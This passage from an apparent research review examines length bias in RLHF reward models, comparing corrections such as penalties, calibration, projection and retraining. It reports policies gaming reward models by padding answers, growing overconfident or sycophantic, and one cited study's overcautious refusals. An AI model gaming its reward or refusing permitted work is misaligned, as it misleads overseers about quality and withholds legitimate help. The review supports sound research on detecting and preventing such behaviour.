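The stronger penalty shortened answers by 34 tokens compared with no penalty. Stated confidence rose, TriviaQA accuracy fell by 15 points and MMLU accuracy didn't change. The policies trained without a penalty kept the starting model's accuracy and confidence, so the penalty caused the fall in TriviaQA accuracy and the rise in confidence. Sycophancy didn't change significantly. With the weaker penalty, the changes in accuracy and confidence were within or close to the noise.

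Lamparth and colleagues classify the result as harmful substitution, with confidence as the new bias. Their explanation is that reward models tend to favour confident answers and that hedging makes answers longer, so a length penalty removes the hedges. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it, because they did not measure whether the reward model gave confident answers higher scores on the policy's own outputs.

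The gap between average confidence and accuracy widened from 0.24 to 0.43, but 0.15 of that increase came from lower accuracy and only 0.04 from higher confidence. Some other effect of the penalty could have made the answers worse. Refusals would also lower accuracy, and Lamparth and colleagues didn't count them, although they consider an increase in refusals unlikely. The 95% interval for accuracy under the stronger penalty runs from 0.29 to 0.52, which suggests that the four seeds gave quite different results.

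There was also little length bias to correct. Without a penalty, training lengthened the average answer by only 12 tokens, partly because the team capped answers at 256 tokens. The stronger penalty made answers much shorter than the starting model's. A penalty of 4, which roughly restored the original length, did much less damage. The experiment is therefore good evidence that penalising length too heavily can harm something else, but weaker evidence that a penalty just large enough to remove the length bias would do so.

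A fixed length penalty may also make policies refuse too many requests. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which Yuchun Miao and colleagues applied such a penalty during PPO on three other language models. The policies still got worse late in training, which Miao and colleagues attributed to overcautious refusals. They gave examples but did not compare refusals with those of an unpenalised policy.

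A reward model can have many biases besides length that a policy could exploit. Zifan Wang, Iván Arcuschin and Arthur Conmy audited the Skywork model used in the GRPO experiment, testing 17 suspected biases by rewriting answers without changing their length. The model rewarded ten features that a language-model judge disliked, including triple spaces between words and a fabricated quotation from a named official. A length correction would leave all of these biases in place, though a policy would not necessarily learn to exploit any of them.

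### Two length corrections under best-of-64

Lamparth and colleagues also tested two published length corrections on the five reward models from Fein and colleagues' projection experiments. One was the projection itself, which Lamparth and Fein had helped to develop. The other was a calibration method by Zeyu Huang, Zihan Qiu and colleagues. Like the method compared with CIRM earlier, it uses a locally weighted regression to predict reward from length, then subtracts the prediction. As in the earlier best-of-64 test, each reward model picked one of 64 answers to each prompt.

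On chat prompts from AlpacaEval, calibration reduced the average absolute correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037 when the team pooled answers to all prompts. But best-of-N sampling compares only answers to the same prompt, and within prompts this average rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116.

Suppose, for example, that one prompt has answers of length 1 and 2, both with a score of 0, and another has answers of length 5 and 6, both with a score of 4. Length makes no difference within either prompt, but a regression pooled across both gives it a slope of 0.94, because the second prompt has longer answers and higher scores. Subtracting 0.94 points per unit of length brings the pooled slope to zero, but the shorter answer now scores higher on both prompts.

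The table shows correlations within prompts before and after calibration. It also gives the length-controlled win rate (%) of answers chosen after calibration against those chosen before it, and the accuracy (%) of the chosen GSM8K solutions.

| Reward model | AlpacaEval correlation | AlpacaEval win rate | GSM8K correlation | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 → 0.048 | 50.4 | 0.297 → 0.015 | 32.8 → 32.3 |
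| RewardBench 2 Llama 8B | −0.061 → −0.099 | 48.7 | 0.030 → 0.146 | 71.5 → 67.9 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.134 → −0.065 | 50.1 | 0.022 → 0.112 | 68.3 → 68.3 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.065 → −0.138 | 48.2 | −0.005 → 0.134 | 71.9 → 71.3 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 → −0.228 | 51.2 | −0.024 → 0.074 | 65.8 → 66.2 |

The four newer models ended up favouring short answers on AlpacaEval and long ones on GSM8K. Two of the five win rates fell significantly below 50%, though all five were close to it. Lamparth and colleagues classify those two as either overcorrection or harmful substitution, and can't say which because they didn't measure any other features. They used the default calibration strength, which users can adjust.

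Projection, by contrast, brought the correlation within prompts closer to zero for all five models on AlpacaEval.

These results support a narrower conclusion than the impossibility theorem. The change within prompts was already measurable in the 64 candidates before the reward model chose any of them, so a better audit would have detected it. But even that audit wouldn't have predicted quality, since the smallest Skywork model had both the strongest correlation after calibration (−0.228) and the best win rate.

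### Length and sycophancy in eight language models

Substitution is more likely if spurious features tend to occur together. Lamparth and colleagues looked for a link between length and sycophancy in 14,375 responses from eight language models, using an existing dataset. The prompts were posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, limited to cases where other users had judged the poster to be at fault.

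Responses that a language-model judge marked as endorsing the author were on average 124.5 characters shorter than other responses, after adjusting for the model and the prompt (95% interval 109 to 140). The difference was 73 characters after adjusting only for the model. When the models gave a separate verdict on whether the author was at fault, sycophantic verdicts were not reliably associated with shorter or longer written responses.

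If a policy's answers tend to be longer when they disagree with the user, a length penalty could make the policy more sycophantic. But those answers may be longer only because disagreement takes more explanation, and the penalty could instead shorten both kinds of answer. The GRPO experiment found no significant rise in sycophancy, but it measured whether policies gave in to objections, which is a different behaviour.

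According to Lamparth and colleagues, however, Mohammad Beigi and colleagues found in 2026 that policies optimised to exploit verbosity also became more sycophantic, and vice versa. For such a policy, reducing the reward for length might reduce sycophancy too.

### Methods that retrain the reward model

The impossibility theorem covers a fixed correction applied to a finished reward. Selection by prompt-free gap, tie training, patterning and DIR instead produce a new reward model, in which the weights on other features can also change. Lamparth and colleagues make the same distinction for DPO, and prove the impossibility result only for corrections applied directly to the implicit reward. They expect it to extend to changes in the loss or the data, but don't prove this. The sufficiency theorem also applies to these methods, because it only compares two policies, however the developer obtained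 them.

In the two-feature example, retraining the reward model on the same preference pairs without length as an input can make a large difference. In the small-gap approximation from Moya and colleagues' theory, the new weight on confidence is 0.5 plus the correlation between length and confidence in the training pairs. The correlation between them in the policy's own answers is still −0.5.

| Correlation in training pairs | New confidence weight | Shift in length | Shift in confidence |
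|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.25 | +0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | +1 |

When the training pairs have the same correlation as the policy's answers, retraining removes the shift in length and leaves confidence at its level under the original reward, whereas subtracting the length term raised confidence by 0.5. But if confident answers in the training pairs also tend to be longer, some of the credit for length shifts to confidence, and retraining does more harm than subtraction.

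The calculation applies most directly to methods that keep length out of the representation, such as CARD and DIR. As a developer adds more ties that differ only in length, tie training approaches the same weights. Ties that also differ in confidence would reduce the weights on both length and confidence, which is safer. Subtraction leaves the weight on confidence unchanged, whereas retraining can change it. An audit that measures confidence would detect that change, but predicting its effect on the policy would also require knowing how length and confidence correlate in the policy's answers.

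### The evidence in 30 papers

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods for reducing bias in reward models or in DPO. None reported enough evidence to certify success as the review defines it. In five cases, true reward fell in at least one setting. For two of these, the calibration and projection methods, it fell in the best-of-64 tests. Twelve others reported that an optimised policy or best-of-N sampling gave better answers, but did not report how a stated list of other spurious features had changed. The remaining 13 did not measure the change in true reward under optimisation. None of the 30 papers measured stated confidence in the policy's answers.

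The review shows that evidence of success is missing, but it does not show that these methods caused substitution. By the paper's definitions, a gain in true reward rules out overcorrection and harmful substitution on the prompts tested. Lamparth and colleagues nevertheless list harmful substitution as possible for the twelve papers with gains. This could be true only if the measured gains were misleading, for example because the judge rewards confident answers as much as the reward model does.

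Some of the policy results in earlier sections are therefore stronger evidence than others. The gains in mathematics after PPO with CausalRM are hard to attribute to a judge's preferences, because each problem has a known answer. Win rates on AlpacaEval could more easily reflect a shared bias, even when they control for length. The GRPO runs with BiasReducer come closer to providing the evidence that Lamparth and colleagues ask for, because the judge rated sycophancy and verbosity as well as quality, but not overconfidence.

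A contaminated success may be good enough for a developer who only wants a better policy. The contamination matters more over several rounds of training, because a bias that is harmless in one round could grow in the next. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing each correction with best-of-N sampling or a short training run on at least two reference policies from different model families. They also recommend reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy alongside quality.

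### How well benchmark accuracy predicts the policy

A reward model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark is an imperfect guide to how good a policy it will train, even without a bias correction. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) attributes part of the problem to the choice of test data. During training, the reward model scores only the current policy's answers to the training prompts, so accuracy on very different prompts and answers may be misleading.

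Xueru Wen and colleagues measured how a reward model's accuracy relates to the regret of a policy optimised against it in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024). Regret is the true reward a policy loses because it was trained on the learned reward instead of the true one. The researchers trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise, optimised a policy against each, and treated the other reward models in turn as the true reward. Higher accuracy on RewardBench was associated with lower regret, but reward models with similar accuracy could still produce policies with quite different regret.

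Lamparth and colleagues found a rank correlation for this relationship of 0.75 with best-of-N sampling and 0.61 with PPO, where 1 would mean that accuracy predicted the order perfectly. A moderate penalty on drift raised the PPO figure to 0.67. Testing more answers per prompt improved the correlation by only about 0.05. The weaker relationship for PPO matches what Malik and colleagues found with RewardBench 2.

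These correlations may overstate how well accuracy predicts policy quality when the reward model has been corrected for a bias. Wen and colleagues varied the amount of label noise, and more noise should lower both accuracy and policy quality. Two reward models that differ mainly in length bias might have the same accuracy but train very different policies. Using another reward model in place of the true reward also works poorly if it has the same bias as the one being tested.

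Lamparth and colleagues also cite an experiment by Hamish Ivison and colleagues, who used four reward models to train the same 13-billion-parameter policy with PPO. The reward model with the highest RewardBench score, 79.8, produced the policy with the lowest average score, and one that scored 73.6 produced the policy with the highest. However, the four policies' averages were within 1.2 points of each other and came from single runs, so the order could be due to chance.

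A corrected reward model can also produce a better policy even when its accuracy barely changes. In 2023, Lingfeng Shen and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter reward model on pairs of similar instructions that call for different answers. Its accuracy on ordinary preference tests changed by at most one point, but human raters found the policy trained on it useful 57.8% of the time, compared with 50.9% for the policy trained on the original reward model. This result also comes from a single training run.

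## What the methods must be told and what they cost

Preference labels record which answer won, but not which of its features should count. Every method above therefore adds something that the labels don't contain. Developers who use DIR name the bias, Crome uses a language model to rewrite answers, and selection by prompt-free gap relies on an assumption about prompts.

### Why labels alone are not enough

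If annotators followed a Bradley-Terry model and a developer had unlimited labels on every possible pair of answers, the developer could recover the reward gap between any two answers to the same prompt. A win rate of $P$ implies a gap of $\ln\big(P/(1-P)\big)$. The labels would leave undetermined only a constant added to the scores of all answers to a prompt, which doesn't change their ranking.

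Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of the possible pairs, and many reward functions fit them equally well. Suppose the chosen answer leads by 1 on correctness and by 1 on length in every training pair. Weights on correctness and length of 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or 0.5 and 0.5 all give a reward gap of 1 and so the same loss. On a new pair where the correct answer leads by 1 on correctness but trails by 1 on length, the gaps are 1, −1 and 0. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) cites a similar case from the video game CoinRun, where the coin was always on the right and agents confused running right with getting the coin.

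More varied pairs would separate correctness from length, but they wouldn't show whether length should count. If annotators pick the longer of two equally correct answers 60% of the time, the labels look the same whether the annotators were skimming or found the extra explanation useful. Lamparth and colleagues note that splitting a feature like length into a legitimate and a spurious part requires stronger assumptions, such as interventions on the answers, gold labels or a property that stays the same across distributions.

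### What each method adds

The table lists the outside information behind each method, its extra computation and the kind of out-of-distribution test on which it improved.

| Outside information | Method | Extra computation | Out-of-distribution test passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named bias, labelled in every pair | DIR | 67 minutes of training instead of 50 | Style; PPO |
| Named features, measured by a rule or a judge | PRISM | Measuring the features in every answer | Other preference datasets |
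| Named bias, observed through a surrogate | CARD | Training an autoencoder | Planted cue at a new frequency |
| Named bias, with matched examples | Projection | Scoring the examples; no retraining | Padded and hedged answers |
| Seven named attributes | BiasReducer | Training an encoder; no retraining of the reward model | Style; GRPO |
| Rewriting model and its list of qualities | Crome | Writing and filtering pairs, longer training | Reworded inputs; best-of-N |
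| Judged ties, or an edit that preserves quality | Tie training | Extra pairs, 30% of the training set in the first hotel experiment | Planted correlations reversed |
| Assumption that answers to other prompts are equally bad | RRM | Extra pairs | New prompts; style |
| Benchmark target | Patterning | About 2,000 processor-hours, then retraining | Style, on the target benchmark itself |
| Labels that people verified with tools | Skywork curation | Repeated annotation and training | Style |
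| Unlabelled target data | DIAL | Processing target examples during training | At most the chosen target domain |
| Assumption that prompt-dependence marks what generalises | Selection by prompt-free gap | About 3.7 times the compute per update with four prompts, if half the pairs pass | New prompts; DPO and best-of-N |
| Assumption that good answers reveal the prompt | CARP | Under an hour for the decoder, plus feature extraction | Long and short rewrites |
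| Assumption that close pairs are informative | NormBT | Negligible | Style, by a small margin |
| Assumption that two codes separate causes from cues | CausalRM | 6.5 hours of training instead of 6.2 | Planted phrase at a new frequency; PPO |

Methods that require the developer to name the bias need little computation, but they correct only the biases the developer thought of. Methods that don't require this rely on assumptions that can be wrong for particular features. Prompt-dependence, for example, is a poor guide to abuse or falsehood.

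Tie training replaces some computation with human work, because people have to find or check the ties. To work on natural preference data, the selection method of Moya and colleagues also needs scoring that works on large pools and a principled way to choose the number of ties. Older remedies for shortcuts in ordinary classifiers depend on people too. Moya and colleagues point out that augmentation, reweighting and changes to training often require domain knowledge or explicit labels for the spurious features.

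### High accuracy and failed policies

The ambiguity does damage when a policy exploits it. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, using simulated robots for which they knew the true reward. They added varying amounts of noise to an expert controller, recorded the resulting movements and labelled pairs of recordings by true reward. For each task, they trained a reward model on 52,326 pairs, with inputs that included everything needed to compute the true reward. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one, with three seeds each.

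| Task | Test accuracy of reward model | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward | Learned reward given to the two policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% | 45.0 and 3.4 |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% | 277.2 and 124.0 |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% | 16.6 and 10.3 |

The last column rules out a failure of reinforcement learning, because the policy trained on the learned reward scored well above the policy that could do the task, as measured by that same reward.

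In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded movements approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to favour a smaller signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of a smaller distance. The two are equivalent in front of the face, but past the mouth the signed difference keeps falling below zero, so the policy moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. In the reaching task, fast joint movement correlated slightly with success in the training data, and the robot folded its arm and spun.

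Tien and colleagues then removed irrelevant inputs, which greatly helped the reaching robot but not the feeding robot, whose mistake involved a feature that does matter. A developer who had listed every irrelevant input would therefore still have missed that bias. Hiding the food particles from the reward model cut feeding success from 97% to 4%, although a policy trained on the true reward reached 99% with the particles also hidden. Noisy labels also hurt policies without lowering test accuracy, and some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse behaviour than others with 98.5%.

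Scratching was the hardest case. More data, a larger model, perfect labels and the removal of irrelevant inputs all failed. Performance improved greatly only when the team gave the reward model a ready-made input recording whether a scratch had occurred. Penalising the policy for leaving the training distribution made the results worse, because the policy learned to exploit the penalty too.

Tien and colleagues recommend wider data coverage and collecting new comparisons during training. A few pairs with the spoon behind the head would probably have corrected the feeding reward. Their experiments are small simulations with synthetic labels, so the failure rates don't carry over to chat assistants, but the mechanism does, because a policy can produce answers that no training pair covered.

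### Looking for what stays the same across sources

If preference data come from several sources, a developer can look for features that predict the winner in the same way in all of them. Martin Arjovsky, Léon Bottou, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz proposed this for classifiers in 2019 and called it invariant risk minimisation. The aim is to learn a representation for which the same classifier is optimal in every source.

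The practical version multiplies the model's output by a number $w$, takes the derivative of each source's loss at $w=1$, and penalises its square. If the longer answer wins a fraction $p_e$ of the pairs in source $e$, the derivative for the length-only reward model is

$$\theta\,\big(\sigma(\theta) - p_e\big).$$

If longer answers win 60% of the time in one source ($p_e = 0.6$) and 75% in another ($p_e = 0.75$), only $\theta = 0$ makes both derivatives vanish, so a strong enough penalty removes nearly all of the weight on length. If they win 60% of the time in both, $\theta = 0.41$ also makes both derivatives vanish, and the length bias stays because the method can't detect a bias that all sources share.

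Real sources may also differ too little for the penalty to have much effect. In Singhal and colleagues' three datasets, for example, longer answers won 56 to 63% of the pairs. Fitting the three together gives length a weight of 0.38, which lowers the average loss by 0.018 compared with ignoring length. The average penalty at that weight is about 0.00013, so the developer would have to multiply it by more than a hundred before it mattered.

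Arjovsky and colleagues tested invariant risk minimisation on handwritten digits whose colour predicted the label in training but the opposite label in the test. Ordinary training scored about 17% on the test and invariant risk minimisation about 67%. A classifier that used shape perfectly would score 75%. Elan Rosenfeld, Pradeep Ravikumar and Andrej Risteski later showed that the method can fail even in linear problems unless the number of sources exceeds the number of spurious dimensions. In nonlinear problems, a model can satisfy the method's criterion on the training sources and still behave like an ordinarily trained model on data that differ enough from them.

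Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz then compared methods of this kind on seven image datasets in a 2020 benchmark called DomainBed. With equal tuning effort, no method beat ordinary training by more than about one point on average. They also argued that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, because tuning on the test domain uses information about that domain.

This criticism applies to patterning and CARP, because Wang and colleagues tuned patterning, and Lu and colleagues tuned CARP, on the same benchmarks they used to measure success. It also applies to CIRM. Shinoda and colleagues ran 100 search trials over 16,807 combinations of neuron counts and used 500 RewardBench examples to pick the best. In each case, the benchmark provided information that users of the method would have to find elsewhere.

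The recent successors for reward models use other kinds of invariance. Ye and colleagues' method uses invariance to changes in named features, and DIAL uses invariance between a source and a target domain. CausalRM's theory concerns invariance between environments, but its training loss never compares them. The closest parallel to the DomainBed result is the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, whose best model reached high accuracy on all three RM-Bench splits through better data.

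### The case for keeping an informative cue

Ordinary training keeps cues such as length, which often predict the label for good reasons. Li and colleagues note, for example, that people usually prefer detailed answers, which need more words.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to separate what is useful about length from what isn't. They model an answer's quality as the sum of its desirability (correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity), which doesn't depend on length, and its information mass (measured by conditional entropy), which does.

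They varied desirability by instructing GPT-4 to write biased, illogical, inconsistent, verbose or toxic answers with about the same information mass as its normal ones. A GPT-4 judge preferred these much less often. It also marked down answers made of three copies of a normal response, which are longer but contain no more information. They varied information mass by asking for concise or detailed answers, and the detailed ones won most often. These tests show that desirability and information mass both matter, but not that their effects are additive.

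The human evaluation is more informative about what is lost by removing length. Judges compared GPT-4's answers first with the usual reference answers and then with references in the same 200-word range. The table gives win rates in per cent. The length-controlled column is AlpacaEval's automatic measure.

| GPT-4's instructions | Human, usual reference | Length-controlled, usual reference | Human, reference of similar length |
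|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 35.2 | 29.6 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 54.1 | 56.0 |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 49.4 | 58.9 |

Matching the lengths moved each result about halfway to 50%. The remaining gap presumably reflects differences in content, although the matched references are also different texts, which GPT-4 wrote to a word limit. In the bottom row, the answers have no advantage on the length-controlled measure, but people still preferred them 58.9% of the time when length was similar. A correction that removes everything correlated with length can therefore also remove some real quality.

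Hu and colleagues found the same mixture in models trained with DPO. Training TÜLU 2, an open family of language models, with DPO lengthened the average answer by about 80 words. DPO also raised the win rate against the usual references by 4.7, 6.5 and 8.3 points for the models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Against references of similar length, the gains were 3.2, 5.1 and 7.0 points, so 68% to 84% of the improvement remained.

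Discarding pairs to balance a cue also wastes data. If the longer answer wins 60% of the pairs, a developer can drop a third of those pairs to make the two groups equal, which leaves 80% of the dataset. Standard errors on the other weights then rise by about 12%, if all pairs are equally informative. If the longer answer wins 80%, as in the length-biased dataset of Mao and colleagues, balancing leaves only 40% of the pairs and raises standard errors by 58%. Reweighting the groups so that they have equal influence wastes less, keeping the equivalent of 96% of the pairs in the 60% case and 64% in the 80% case. Mao and colleagues limit the waste by postponing pairs instead of discarding them.

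### When removing a cue pays

Suppose a cue picks the right answer with probability $p$ in training and $q$ in deployment, and $p$ is above one half. A reward model that has nothing else to go on follows the cue and gets a fraction $q$ of the deployment pairs right. Without the cue, it guesses and gets half of them right. The cue therefore changes accuracy by

$$q - \tfrac12,$$

which is a gain while $q$ stays above one half and a loss below it. The value of $p$ decides only which way the model learned to use the cue.

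In an example with 1,000 deployment pairs, the reward model can judge 600 by content and gets 540 of those right. In the other 400, it can't tell the answers apart by content, so it picks the longer one, which was right 60% of the time in training. A model that doesn't use length guesses on those 400 and gets 200 right, for a total of 740.

| Longer answer is right in deployment ($q$) | Correct with length | Correct without length |
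|---|---|---|
| 60% | 780 | 740 |
| 50% | 740 | 740 |
| 40% | 700 | 740 |
| 20% | 620 | 740 |

If 70% of the undecided pairs resemble the training data and 30% come from a policy that pads its answers, with $q$ at 60% and 20% respectively, the average $q$ is 48%. The model then ranks 8 fewer pairs correctly because it uses length, even though length still helps on most of the prompts.

The Bradley-Terry loss sets a stricter standard, because a cue that has become less reliable also makes the model overconfident. For the length-only model, removing the cue lowers the loss whenever

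$$q < \frac{-\ln\big(2(1-p)\big)}{\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)}.$$

The threshold is 55% for $p = 0.6$ and 66% for $p = 0.8$. Reinforcement learning uses the size of the scores as well as their order, so this threshold can matter even when accuracy hasn't fallen.

A real reward model uses other evidence besides length, so the break-even point for a length penalty depends on how heavily the model already relies on length. Shinoda and colleagues tested a penalty on RewardBench and measured accuracy separately for pairs with a longer and a shorter chosen answer. The penalty lowered FsfairX's accuracy from 95.1% to 93.5% when the chosen answer was longer and raised it from 77.9% to 85.1% when it was shorter. At those rates, the penalty improves overall accuracy unless the longer answer is right in more than 81% of pairs. GRM, which was about equally accurate on both kinds of pair without the penalty,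 lost 1.8 points when the chosen answer was longer and gained 1.7 when it was shorter, so the penalty improves its overall accuracy only when the longer answer is right in fewer than 48% of pairs.

The strongest reason to expect a low $q$ is that optimisation changes it. In the answers that people and language models ordinarily write, extra length often comes with extra information. But a policy rewarded for length can add words without information, as in the answers that Hu and colleagues pasted three times, and it will do so if that is the easiest way to raise its score. The feeding robot did the equivalent when it moved the spoon past the mouth. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) reports that, in InfoRM's representation, answers that exploit the reward lie much farther from the starting model's answers than normal ones do, so a developer could watch for growth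 in this distance as a possible warning sign.

A developer who is unsure about $q$ can give length partial weight. For the length-only model, the best weight in deployment is $\ln\big(q/(1-q)\big)$, which is 0.41 for $q = 0.6$, 0.20 for $q = 0.55$ and zero for $q = 0.5$. Adding one tie for every ordinary pair reduced the fitted weight from 0.41 to 0.20, so that ratio suits a developer who expects the longer answer to be right 55% of the time in deployment.
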